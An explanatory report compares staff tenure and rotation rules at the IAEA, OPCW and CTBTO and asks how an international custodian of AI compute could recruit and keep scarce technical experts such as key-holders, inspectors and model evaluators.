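# Staff rotation and the recruitment of scarce technical experts in international secretariats, with the case of a custodian for AI compute

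## What is an international secretariat, and what would one do with control over AI compute?

An international secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organisation. Member states govern the organisation by sending delegates to an assembly or board, which decides policy and votes on the budget. Between meetings, the secretariat prepares papers, runs programmes and keeps the accounts. In a technical organisation, it also does work that few delegates could do themselves, such as inspecting a nuclear plant.

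Secretariats vary widely in size. The United Nations Secretariat had about 35,000 staff in more than 210 places in 2018, according to *The Secretariat of the United Nations*, a legal commentary. The CTBTO, the Vienna body preparing to monitor the worldwide ban on nuclear test explosions, has nearly 300 people from around 90 countries. It lists five divisions in *The Provisional Technical Secretariat*: one each for the network of monitoring stations, the data centre that receives their signals, on-site inspections, law and external relations, and administration. Governments appoint only one of its officials, the Executive Secretary, who reports to them on the work of all the others.

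The CTBTO limits how many years a professional may normally stay, as do the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). This practice is called rotation. It is an odd rule for bodies whose work takes years to learn, and the case for it starts with whom the staff work for.

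### Independence from governments

Under Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions about their work from any government or other outside authority. Member states undertake to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence how they do their work. People who work under this rule are international civil servants, who keep their nationality but take orders only from the organisation.

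Only states sign the Charter, so only states promise not to try to influence the staff. A company that pressures an official breaks no promise, even if the official who complies breaches the ban on outside instructions. This gap matters little for an organisation that deals mainly with governments, but it would matter a good deal for one that ruled on the plans of AI companies.

Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff according to regulations that the General Assembly establishes. The "paramount consideration" must be efficiency, competence and integrity, but recruiters must also pay "due regard" to hiring from as wide a geographical range as possible. According to *The Secretariat of the United Nations*, the International Court of Justice interpreted "paramount" in 1987 to mean that competence normally outweighs any other consideration but is not the only one, so an organisation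 may lawfully take nationality into account.

An early edition of the IAEA's staff rules shows how these principles become terms of employment. *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) required every staff member to swear or affirm that they would act with only the agency's interests in view. They could not accept a gift, honour or pay from a government or other outside source without the Director General's approval, which he could give only in exceptional cases. They could vote but otherwise had to stay out of politics. Their duty of discretion continued after they left. They could keep their national feelings but were expected to show reserve about them. The United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* sets out the same ethic, listing competence, integrity, impartiality, independence and discretion as the traditions on which the service relies.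 The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which oversees conditions of employment across the UN system, annexed the current text to its *Report of the International Civil Service Commission for 2025* (2025).

An oath does not remove incentives, though. The 1975 regulations also let the Director General take people on loan from another employer (secondment) and refund that employer the cost of keeping up their pension and health insurance. These people expect to go back, so even without instructions from their ministry or laboratory, they may wonder how a decision in Vienna will look when they return. Staff whose contracts will run out in mid-career face much the same incentive, so the type of contract probably affects independence as much as the oath does.

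### Grades and contracts

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has a staff structure typical of the UN system. It hires general staff locally for clerical and support work, recruits professionals mostly from abroad, and places directors above them. Professional grades run from P-1 to P-5, followed by D-1 and D-2 for directors, and experience largely determines a person's grade. UNFPA, the UN's population fund, has parallel grades for professionals hired in their own countries. It normally asks for an advanced degree plus no experience for the first grade, two years for the second, five for the third and seven for the fourth. Such systems suit machine learning less well than fields where careers build slowly, since a person three years out of a doctorate may know more about training a very large model than someone with fifteen years in computing.

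The ICSC's framework has three kinds of contract, which the staff federation FICSA describes in *ICSC Appointment Types and Staff Categories*. A continuing appointment is open-ended. A fixed-term appointment normally lasts one to five years, after which the organisation decides whether to renew it based on its own interests and the person's performance and conduct. Temporary appointments meet short-term needs. UNFPA, for instance, uses them to cover extended leave or to staff a project.

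The difference between these contracts is clearest when they end. Under the IAEA's 1975 regulations, a Director General who wanted to dismiss a permanent staff member after probation needed a specific ground, such as the abolition of the post, ill health, poor work or a failure of integrity. A fixed-term contract expired on its end date with no notice required, and the holder had no right to expect another term. Whoever decides on renewals therefore has power over fixed-term staff that no one has over permanent staff.

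Rotation limits the total number of years a person can serve. At the limit they must leave, even if their work is good and their manager wants to keep them. A fixed-term contract doesn't impose this limit by itself, because unless the rules cap total service, an organisation can keep renewing a five-year contract until the holder retires.

### A custodian for AI compute

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest AI input to regulate. Big data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and regulators can count the chips and the calculations they perform. The supply chain also has few companies, and only one at some steps. The paper compares training a model with enriching uranium, since both turn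 a scarce physical input into something with peaceful and dangerous uses.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear material is imperfect. Chips give off no radiation that border detectors could pick up. More seriously, once somebody publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a person with moderate skill can use the model without the compute used to train it. Control over compute therefore has to take effect before release.

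A compute custodian would be an international organisation whose approval developers would need for certain large uses of compute, chiefly the biggest training runs and the deployment of the resulting models. A run could go ahead only if enough of the organisation's key-holders consented. Suppose there are nine key-holders and six must consent. A government or company that wants to push through a dangerous run must then win over six people, and any four can stop it. Requiring eight consents would make improper approval harder to obtain, but any two people could then block anything. Sastry and colleagues discuss giving several parties votes or vetoes over large training runs, with the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent, and warn that anyone with a veto gains great power.

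Researchers have sketched ways to enforce such decisions through the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would carry out particular training runs only with a licence signed by one or more authorities. The licences could be temporary, so an authority could end its permission by declining to renew it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies a similar idea to finished models. Developers could train and test a model but not deploy it until an oversight body, or several parties jointly, released a key. This would not prevent misuse within the developer's organisation.

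None of this hardware is ready for the job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chips that meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of them in place. A custodian founded sooner would presumably have to rely on data-centre records, inspections and the judgement of its staff.

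As of December 2026, no international secretariat controls AI compute, but governments have become more interested in AI. At this year's UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). In September, more than twenty leaders called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly a UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). By the end of October, more than thirty had endorsed a call that included an international AI agency (PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). Scholars have also proposed designs, including an agency modelled on the IAEA (Belfield, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025).

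Diplomacy is far behind the designs for a common authority over AI compute. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that on 23 November, at the close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the result as a political appeal, not an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres wants national approaches that fit together, which is much less than a common authority. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His November understanding with President Xi, that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use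 AI, appears in no written statement. In the latest news, from 4 December, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others signed ten principles for responsible development, which create no body that could refuse a training run.

### Whom a custodian would have to hire

The key-holders would read each application, hear the technical advice and decide. A key-holder who does not understand that advice well enough to question it adds very little, because the adviser is then really making the decision.

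Hardware and security engineers would manage the keys and the locks on the chips, and defend both against states with large intelligence services. Recruiters would struggle to find people who understand both the engineering and its purpose. Ansari observes that policy researchers write nearly all the work on hardware controls without engaging closely with the technology, and that hardware engineers rarely work on governance.

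Inspectors would visit data centres and check that the chips are where their owners declared them and are doing what the owners claim. Ansari argues that locks on chips need to be tamper-evident, as in IAEA verification, but not tamper-proof. That standard is easier for the hardware to meet but demands more of staff, who have to notice the tampering. Inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation with a power meter. Software that sorts computing jobs by type has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy where data centres cooperate, but researchers have yet to test it systematically against operators who disguise their work. Inspectors would therefore need to know enough machine learning to recognise suspicious activity.

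Model evaluators would test trained models for dangerous abilities before the key-holders ruled on deployment. They would also have to help revise the thresholds above which a developer must apply, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such rules at least once a year. Lawyers would interpret the mandate and handle challenges to refusals, and administrators would run recruitment, payroll, translation and staff vetting.

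Much of this list resembles the staff of the CTBTO's five divisions, which include monitors, analysts, inspectors, lawyers and administrators, but the key-holders have no counterpart there. The CTBTO's staff collect and analyse evidence of nuclear tests, and governments decide what to do about it. A custodian's staff would themselves approve or refuse projects worth billions, and a state or company that wanted a particular answer would know whom to approach.

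People get better at this kind of work the longer they serve, but they may also become entrenched. If the same nine people hold the keys for twenty years, they will know the tricks that applicants try. They may also become the only people who understand how the system works, which makes them hard to question and risky to replace. The IAEA's 1975 regulations reflected both concerns. They required the agency to keep its permanent staff to the minimum compatible with efficient operation, but also to give the "fullest regard" to the experience of existing staff when filling vacancies.

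The other problem is that few people have the skills a custodian would need, and the companies whose training runs it would judge pay them far more than the UN salary scale is likely to offer. Rotation makes the shortage worse. A custodian with sixty technical specialists and a ten-year limit must find at least six replacements a year on average, and a five-year limit raises that to twelve, even if nobody resigns early. Vacancies among the key-holders would also shift power. If the rules require six of nine key-holders to consent, three vacancies give each remaining key-holder a veto.

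## How long may staff stay at the IAEA, the OPCW and the test-ban organisation?

All three organisations normally let a professional stay for seven years. They differ in who can extend this. The IAEA's Director General decides case by case. At the OPCW, the member states adopted the limit themselves, and the Director-General can exceed it only as far as they agree. The CTBTO's Executive Secretary can make exceptions under an internal directive.

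### The IAEA

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, but the limit on how many years staff may stay comes from the staff rules.

*Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (Zhang and Inomata, 2012) found a limit of five years plus two. Zhang and Inomata were inspectors from the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews management across the UN system. The text of the rule appears in *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021), in which the head of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) compared that agency's limits with those of five other organisations. A first IAEA contract normally lasted three years, with the first year on probation. The IAEA could then add two years if it still needed the work and the person still did it well. These five years were the "normal tour of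 service", and a 1993 notice warned staff to presume that no extension would follow.

Staff could stay longer only by exception. The Director General could add up to two years, normally their last, for "programmatic or other compelling reasons". Alternatively, the agency could offer a long-term appointment, a five-year contract that it could renew until the person retired.

The agency has also tightened how it counts years of service. Under the 1993 notice, a staff member who won an unrelated job in another division started again with a new three-year contract, so a specialist could in principle have stayed for decades by changing jobs at the right times. The later staff rule counts all unbroken service, whatever the post or type of contract, except time in the General Service (the clerical and support grades, which have no limit). Only a gap of more than a year resets the count. Someone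 who leaves after seven years may therefore return a little over a year later, and the rule doesn't cap how many people may do this. A General Service employee promoted to a professional post comes under the limit, but one who held a five-year contract before the promotion may return to a General Service post afterwards.

IRENA still quoted the five-plus-two rule in May 2021. By October 2025 the IAEA was telling applicants on its *Professional staff* page that the first contract typically lasts three years and that the maximum tour is normally seven. The limit is still seven years, but on this wording the sixth and seventh no longer look like an exception. The change probably matters most to applicants with families, who would previously have had to plan on leaving Vienna after five years. The agency says it rotates staff mainly so that member states get their nationals back with new expertise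 and the agency gets a steady supply of people with recent experience elsewhere.

Staff Rule 3.03.1(C)(4) governs long-term appointments. The agency may grant one if an essential function needs continuity or if it has some other compelling reason. The manager's proposal must cover three points:

- whether the function attached to the post needs continuity;
- whether the person's conduct and performance are of the "highest degree of excellence";
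- whether the person's technical skills will stay useful for the whole of their expected service.

The last is the hardest to judge. For a 35-year-old who may stay until retirement, it means forecasting the agency's needs about thirty years ahead. The agency might be able to predict that it will still need an inspector of enrichment plants, but it is hard to see how anyone could predict this for a machine-learning engineer.

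The Joint Advisory Panel on Professional Staff discusses the proposals twice a year and makes recommendations to the Director General. Zhang and Inomata reported that the Director General approved about 20 to 25 after each meeting. No written policy limits the number of these appointments, but successive Directors General have kept them to no more than about 40 per cent of professional staff.

When the agency reaches that ceiling, it can make a new long-term appointment only after a current holder leaves. A person's chances then depend partly on when other people retire, which is not among the criteria in the staff rule. The inspectors heard about two equally competent staff members whose managers had recommended both for long-term contracts. The agency needed both, but one got the contract and the other had to leave, with no convincing reason for the choice.

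Most of the member-state representatives and officials whom Zhang and Inomata interviewed wanted to keep rotation. Most staff who answered their survey opposed it or wanted reform, although only 37 per cent of staff responded. The inspectors did not challenge the policy itself, but recommended that the Director General apply the criteria strictly and consistently and record how each decision was reached. They also recommended limiting the Director General, who decided which experts could stay, to two successive terms, a limit that evidently did not exist in 2012.

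### The OPCW

The OPCW limits total service to seven years under Staff Regulation 4.4, which the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all member states, adopted in 1999. The regulation makes the OPCW a "non-career organisation" that grants no permanent contracts. A first contract normally lasts no more than three years, and extensions become "progressively more difficult" to obtain. The Director-General may exempt language staff and locally recruited support staff. Holders of the top posts get three years and up to four one-year extensions, also a maximum of seven years in total.

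The OPCW's member states began to relax the seven-year limit before it had forced many people out. The organisation opened in 1997, so its first recruits were due to leave from 2004. In April 2003, a special session of the Conference authorised the Director-General to keep some staff beyond seven years, to avoid damaging the organisation's finances and operations. It also set average turnover at one-seventh of the staff per year, the rate a seven-year limit produces when recruitment is steady. This let the OPCW replace its founding staff over several years instead of losing most of them at about the same time.

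In 2011 the Conference decided that this authority would end on 29 April 2016. Until then it would cover only the work of verifying and inspecting the destruction of chemical weapons, and nobody who benefited from it could serve more than ten years in total. The Conference described this as a one-time measure that set no precedent.

#### Rehiring inspectors

The Conference had created a new exception before the old one expired. Under the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014), the Director-General could rehire a former inspector for up to three years if at least a year had passed since the person's last contract. The Director-General could do so only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available, and rehired staff could make up no more than 20 per cent of the inspectors. The Conference again said that the decision set no precedent for most other categories of staff,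 and scheduled a review for 2017.

Since then it has renewed the power four times. The 2017 renewal followed a recommendation from the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states that meets several times a year. The Council's text, the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2017), required a "break in service" of no stated length instead of a full year away. It also ruled out any extension or second rehiring, which in most cases limits an inspector's total service to ten years. The Council still called the measure "exceptional and interim", but in the same text described rehiring as a critical requirement for continuity in the inspectorate.

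The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019) kept these terms and put more weight on having returning inspectors pass on their knowledge through mentoring, cross-training and contributions to technical databases. The next renewal had a more urgent reason. According to *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022), the pandemic had cut inspections so sharply that newer inspectors lacked the experience to earn promotion, while 21 team leaders would reach their tenure limit in 2023.

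If those team leaders served the standard seven years, they joined in 2016, when the earlier authority to extend contracts ended. It looks as though many experienced inspectors left together that year and their replacements were due to leave together seven years later. A fixed limit has this effect whenever an organisation hires a large group at once. Any new body has to hire its first staff this way, so it would face the problem from the start unless it gave them contracts of different lengths.

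The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) again renewed the power to rehire inspectors, and changed the 20 per cent cap so that it applies to authorised inspector posts instead of inspectors in service. If the organisation had 100 authorised posts but had filled only 80, the old cap would have allowed 16 rehired inspectors and the new one would allow 20. The change makes rehiring easier when the inspectorate is short of people, which is also when the organisation is most likely to need it.

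#### Extensions and second tenures for other staff

For most other professionals, the seven-year limit remained firm until 2023. Member states discussed changes from 2020 to 2022 but did not agree to relax the limit. The Executive Council then asked the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama to lead another attempt. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) describes five meetings between September and November of that year. The great majority of delegations supported modest changes, and several pointed to the greater flexibility at the IAEA and the CTBTO.

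The delegations came close to agreement on the proposal that succeeded, which was to let the Director-General extend contracts by a year at a time, up to three times. They could not agree on a second proposal, to allow the rehiring of former staff in general. Opponents feared that it would further disadvantage regions that already had few people in the secretariat, and they noted that the OPCW could already rehire inspectors. Their concern is understandable, because former staff come disproportionately from the countries that have supplied staff in the past, and a candidate with seven years' experience has an obvious advantage over a newcomer.

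The Conference therefore adopted only the first proposal, on 30 November 2023. *Amendment of the OPCW Tenure Policy* (OPCW, 2023) allows extensions of one year at a time, up to three years beyond the seven-year limit, for no more than ten positions at once. The post must need continuity in a specific function or project, and the person must show the highest degree of excellence in conduct, performance and knowledge management. These criteria resemble the IAEA's, but the IAEA can keep an inspector until retirement, while the OPCW can keep one for ten years at most.

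New Zealand brought the rehiring proposal back a year later, this time with Mexico. At its November 2024 session, the Conference left the decision to the Executive Council, which adopted the text on 6 March 2025. *Amendment of the OPCW Tenure Policy to Allow Rehiring on an Exceptional Basis* (OPCW, 2025) allows the Director-General to designate positions for which former staff can apply alongside other candidates. Former staff should normally have been away for at least three years, though the Director-General may waive this. Those rehired get a second tenure of seven years, with no extensions, and can return in this way only once. No more than 20 people may hold such posts at any time.

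The Council seems to have written the text with the 2023 objection in mind. Former staff have to compete for the job, and the Director-General must report every year on how the change affects geographical and gender balance. But the decision goes much further than the inspector scheme. A person can now serve fourteen years, twice the nominal limit, and neither amendment appears to stop someone who had a three-year extension the first time from reaching seventeen. The decision also extends rehiring to staff in general, although the Conference had insisted in 2014 that the inspector scheme set no precedent for them.

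The Council and the Conference do not appear to have reopened the question later in 2025. The OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) lists implementation of the tenure policy as one of eight items under administrative and financial matters at the July session. The Conference's November agenda, in the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), had no separate item on tenure. Two of the exceptions came up for review in 2026 and may have changed since. The Conference was due to review the rehiring of inspectors at its thirty-first session, and the three-year trial of contract extensions ended in November 2026. The Council will review second tenures in 2027.

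The OPCW's approach is slow. It took about five years of talks to agree on limited flexibility for staff other than inspectors. But the member states know how many exceptions the Director-General can make and on what terms, and they receive an annual report on them. The IAEA's staff have less certainty, because the 40 per cent ceiling is only a practice of successive Directors General.

### The CTBTO

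Under the CTBTO's *Staff Regulations and Rules* (2023), all staff hold fixed-term appointments of up to three years at a time. The Executive Secretary may renew these appointments, but must bear in mind the organisation's "non-career nature" when doing so. The regulations and rules themselves do not cap total service at seven years or any other length.

The CTBTO's seven-year limit comes from a lower-ranking document, Administrative Directive No. 20, which IRENA quotes. The directive also makes rotation an important consideration in every appointment. General Service staff are exempt unless the CTBTO recruited them internationally. The CTBTO confirmed in a recent vacancy notice that the limit is still in force, linking it to rotation, knowledge transfer and succession planning.

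The OPCW's 2011 decision allowed some staff to stay for ten years, so Zhang and Inomata were wrong to write in 2012 that everyone subject to rotation at the OPCW and the CTBTO had to leave "without exception". The CTBTO's directive, at least in the version that IRENA quotes, also lets the Executive Secretary keep someone beyond seven years if the secretariat would otherwise lose essential expertise or institutional memory.

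The CTBTO's procedure is stricter than the IAEA's. A special panel assesses the post holder alongside other candidates and makes a recommendation to the Executive Secretary. Staff who want to stay must show that they are better than the other candidates, whereas the IAEA's criteria concern only the individual and the post. This gives outsiders a chance at the job and protects the organisation from keeping a good employee when a better candidate has applied. But the panel can compare only the people who apply, and outside specialists have little reason to apply if the holder seems likely to keep the post. As at the IAEA, staff who leave may return after more than a year away.

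Other kinds of contract offer no easy way round the limit. The CTBTO caps short-term staff appointments at 729 days, one day short of two years. Consultants and temporary assistants may work no more than 130 days in total, and the organisation does not count them as staff.

### The three rules compared

The table gives the OPCW's rules as they stood after the 2025 decision, before the reviews of 2026.

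| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal limit for professionals | Seven years; formerly five, with two more by exception | Seven years | Seven years |
| Source of the limit | Staff rules, based on the Statute's demand for a minimum of permanent staff | A staff regulation that the member states adopted | An administrative directive |
| Who is exempt | General Service staff | Language staff and local General Service staff, if the Director-General exempts them | General Service staff, except international recruits |
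| Who may grant exceptions | The Director General, on a panel's advice; long-term appointments can run to retirement, with an informal ceiling of 40 per cent | The Director-General, within limits that member states set: up to three extra years, for no more than ten positions at a time | The Executive Secretary, after a panel compares the post-holder with other candidates |
| Whether a person may return | Yes, after more than a year away | Yes, once: for seven years, normally after three years away, in no more than 20 posts; or as an inspector for up to three years, in no more than 20 per cent of inspector posts | Yes, after more than a year away |

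The IAEA's rule is the most generous for an expert who wants to build a career, but also the least predictable. Most staff will leave after seven years, and some will stay for thirty. At the OPCW, the range of outcomes is easier to predict, but even the most valuable inspector must leave after at most ten years and can return only by applying again.

### Other models

IRENA copied the seven-year limit when it was set up, and soon ran into the same difficulty as the OPCW. Its staff regulations allow its Director-General to grant one extension of up to two years to a professional with a good record whose work needs continuity. Unlike the other three, IRENA applied the limit to its support staff as well. In January 2017, about a year before the earliest recruits would have reached seven years, its member states let everyone then in service stay for up to four more. With both extensions, a member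 of the founding staff could serve for as long as thirteen years.

In 2021 the Director-General asked the member states to exempt support staff from the limit on length of service. The Director-General also proposed allowing extensions of up to three years for professionals, and permanent contracts for some of them after five years of satisfactory service. Without these changes, the Director-General warned, the agency would have to replace its entire staff within a decade.

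The terms for professionals closely follow those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which IRENA included in its comparison. The OECD gives staff below its most senior grades up to five years on fixed-term contracts and may then offer an open-ended one, depending on the person's record, potential and ability to change subject, and on the skills it expects to need. The five years are therefore closer to a long probation than to rotation. This lets an organisation keep its best people without an arbitrary deadline, but it gives up the regular turnover that the IAEA and the OPCW want.

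The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) limits both total service and time in each post. International staff may serve no more than ten years in total. Most professionals may stay in one post for up to seven years, staff at grade P-5 for five, and directors for four. A specialist can therefore gain ten years' experience of the organisation, while the people with the most authority must leave their posts soonest.

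Elsewhere in the UN system, rotation usually means a move from one post to another within the same organisation, as Zhang and Inomata point out. Bodies with many country offices, such as UNFPA, use the word this way, and their staff can change jobs every few years and still have a full career. A secretariat with one headquarters and a few hundred specialists can offer far fewer such moves, because a radionuclide analyst in Vienna has few other posts to move to.

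### Can staff challenge the limit in court?

International organisations generally have immunity from national courts, so their staff take employment disputes to special tribunals. The IAEA and the OPCW use the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The tribunal has dismissed complaints about tenure limits from staff of the OPCW (Judgment 2660) and the IAEA (Judgment 2702).

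The wording of the contracts makes such a case difficult to win. OPCW contracts carry "no expectation of renewal or re-employment", and the IAEA's regulations still give no right to another term. Staff at both organisations accept these terms when they join. The tribunal also generally leaves renewal decisions to the head of the organisation, and intervenes only over defects such as a breach of procedure, an error of law or an abuse of authority.

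Someone who, like the IAEA staff member, lost out to an equally good colleague would therefore do better to challenge how the agency chose than to challenge the limit itself. That requires evidence, which is one reason Zhang and Inomata's recommendation to document each decision matters to staff as well as to the agency.

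## What does rotation cost in expertise and institutional memory?

An organisation loses expertise through a limit on service when the limit removes people who would otherwise have stayed. Those people are hard to count because staff also retire and resign, budget cuts leave posts empty, and the IAEA lets many of its specialists stay past the limit.

### How many people leave the IAEA

The most detailed figures date from October 2011, when 39.5 per cent of the IAEA's professional staff held long-term appointments, according to Zhang and Inomata. That was almost exactly the informal ceiling. The share had ranged between 35 and 40 per cent over the years, and it varied widely within the agency. In the Department of Safeguards, which employs the inspectors, 54 per cent of the 419 professionals had long-term appointments. The share was 29 per cent in management and the offices around the Director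 General, and 18 per cent in the departments that handle nuclear energy, nuclear science, safety and technical cooperation.

The IAEA therefore relied on exceptions to its tenure limit most in its safeguards department, which verifies what states do with their nuclear material. More than half of the department's professionals were outside the limit, so the IAEA is weak evidence that a technical body can rotate all its experts without losing much expertise or institutional memory.

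About 9 per cent of professional staff left in 2011. Of all professional staff, 5.1 per cent retired, 2.1 per cent reached the end of a contract and 1.5 per cent resigned. Zhang and Inomata concluded that under 3.6 per cent, or fewer than 34 people, left because of rotation. That figure is a maximum, because it includes all resignations as well as expired contracts. Expired contracts alone come to about 20 people. The true number is probably between 20 and 34, since a person who takes another job in the sixth year because the contract ends in the seventh counts as a resignation.

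In the same period the Director General approved 40 to 50 long-term appointments a year. If most went to people who had not held one before, roughly two staff members moved into long-term service for each one whose contract ran out. About as many professionals, roughly 48, retired in 2011, as one would expect if a place under the ceiling opens only when somebody leaves.

The Secretariat nevertheless forecast in 2011 that 550 of its 950 regular professional staff would leave within seven years, an average of 79 a year, counting departures for all reasons.

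Newer figures come from the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), which covers the two years to 1 June 2025. The agency then had 1,136 regular professional staff, meaning people on fixed-term contracts of at least a year whose pay comes from the regular budget. During the two years 249 people left and the agency made 175 appointments. That is about 125 departures a year, or nearly 11 per cent of the staff, compared with 9 per cent in 2011. (The numbers don't quite balance. The agency had 1,190 people in these posts in June 2023, and subtracting 249 and adding 175 gives 1,116, so about 20 people must have entered the count in some other way.)

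In its 2025 forecast, the IAEA expects 360 of the 1,136 to leave over the next seven years, 277 because they will reach retirement age and 83 because they are already on a final contract. This forecast and the earlier one may well count different things, so the fall from 58 per cent (550 of 950) to 32 per cent is not good evidence that the agency now rotates far fewer people. The 2025 figure covers only people whose departure date is already fixed. It leaves out anyone who will resign, and anyone still on an earlier contract who will reach the limit before 2032. For example, a person hired in 2024 would normally be gone by 2031 but is not counted in the 360. The forecast works out at 51 departures a year, less than half the rate at which people have actually been leaving.

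The agency expects 78 people to reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027. If a similar number retired in the two years before, about 170 of the 249 people who left did so for other reasons, or 85 a year. That is around 7 per cent of the staff, about twice the 3.6 per cent that Zhang and Inomata gave for rotation and resignation together. Some of the increase may be due to the agency's shortage of money rather than the tenure rule, but the agency did not break the departures down by cause. It also did not give the current share of staff on long-term appointments. The last available figure, 39.5 per cent, is fifteen years old and may no longer hold.

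### What departing staff take with them

Officials told Zhang and Inomata that in some cases key people had left the IAEA without preparing the information and documents their colleagues would need. Some of these departures caused serious disruption and "loss of institutional memory", and sometimes harmed the agency's reputation with its partners. The inspectors did not count the cases or compare them with other kinds of departure, so the officials' accounts are evidence that the problem existed, but they don't show how large it was.

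Handovers also go wrong without rotation. A specialist who resigns at short notice may leave a worse gap than one whose departure date has been known for years. Rotation should make handovers easier to plan, so the agency's poor handovers suggest that it had not organised itself around its own rule. It adopted a corporate policy on managing knowledge only in May 2012, at least nineteen years after it had begun warning staff not to expect an extension. In 2010 it set aside only 0.38 per cent of its regular budget for training, when many other UN organisations typically spent about 1 per cent. An organisation that replaces its experts more often than its peers would need to spend more than they do on training, at least for newcomers.

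The OPCW recorded in November 2024 that 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, had reached their tenure limit in 2023. It also expected inspections of the chemical industry to return to their normal level after the pandemic. It therefore lost its most experienced people as work was picking up and before their successors were ready.

Some knowledge is especially hard to keep because staff rarely use it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member state can request a challenge inspection when it suspects another of a violation, or an investigation of alleged use of chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member state has requested either since the treaty came into force in 1997. The closest experience comes from the special missions the organisation has run over the past decade in Syria, Ukraine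 and elsewhere. An inspector who worked on such a mission in 2016 and served the standard seven years had left by 2023, and the organisation has had to train a replacement without being able to offer the same experience.

Courses can supply some of the expertise that new inspectors lack. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, 11 new inspectors completed their mandatory training. Inspectors practised with live chemical agents in Slovakia and Serbia, set up a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic and took courses in interviewing and negotiation. But experienced inspectors help to deliver the training, so each departure also reduces the capacity to train others. The Secretariat told member states that the seven-year maximum makes it hard to keep the right balance of technical specialities, and that it also affects inspector training, help to national authorities, knowledge transfer and succession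 planning.

All of this evidence comes from the Secretariat itself, which had an interest in stressing its difficulties to the governments that could relax the rule. In the same note, it reported that it had stayed ready to carry out both kinds of operation throughout the year, so by its own account the limit has caused strain but not failure. The member states were also cautious when they adopted extensions in 2023, writing that the tenure policy "may pose limitations" on the Secretariat's ability to do its job as well as possible.

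Internal audit would be a more independent source. The OPCW's *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2023) lists an audit of inspector recruitment and promotion among the office's assignments for 2022, the year before the 35 left. The office also found that the OPCW had carried out only 66 per cent of the recommendations from the previous five years of audits and evaluations, partly because some required system-wide changes or money it did not have. So even if auditors find a weakness in how the OPCW replaces its experts, fixing it may take years.

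Governments' actions are perhaps more persuasive than anything the Secretariat has written. Although they wanted a non-career organisation, they have kept renewing the permission to rehire inspectors. The OPCW (2019) justified this partly by its continuing efforts to "build up a viable knowledge management system", which suggests that the organisation, then 22 years old, still did not have one.

According to the OPCW's vacancy notice *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, each rehired inspector's work plan includes specific duties to pass on knowledge and coach colleagues. The Secretariat reported in 2025 that rehiring had noticeably improved its work, but gave no measurements. The decision to rehire former staff at least shows that the tenure limit had removed some people the OPCW still needed.

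### How much of the time does a competent person fill the post?

None of the evidence so far measures the loss, but a simple calculation can give a rough estimate. It requires assumptions about how long a newcomer takes to become fully competent and how long a post stays empty between holders.

Suppose, for illustration, that a newcomer needs 18 months. The IAEA's recruitment times for 2011 offer a starting point for estimating how long the post stays empty. According to Zhang and Inomata, the agency took 15 weeks on average to draft a vacancy notice and another 23 weeks to get from advertising the post to approving an appointment, a total of 38 weeks, or 8.7 months.

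One full cycle for a post consists of one person's stay plus the gap before the next person arrives. With a seven-year stay the steps are:

- the person serves 84 months, and the cycle lasts 84 + 8.7 = 92.7 months;
- the person is fully competent for 84 − 18 = 66 of those months;
- the post therefore has a fully competent holder for 66 ÷ 92.7 = 71 per cent of the time.

A specialist who stays 25 years serves 300 months and is fully competent for 282 of them. The cycle lasts 308.7 months, so the share of time with a fully competent person in the post rises to 91 per cent. A team of sixty specialists would then have about 55 fully competent people on an average day, instead of about 43.

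| Length of stay | Post empty for 38 weeks between holders | No gap between holders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 61% | 70% |
| 7 years | 71% | 79% |
| 10 years | 79% | 85% |
| 25 years | 91% | 94% |

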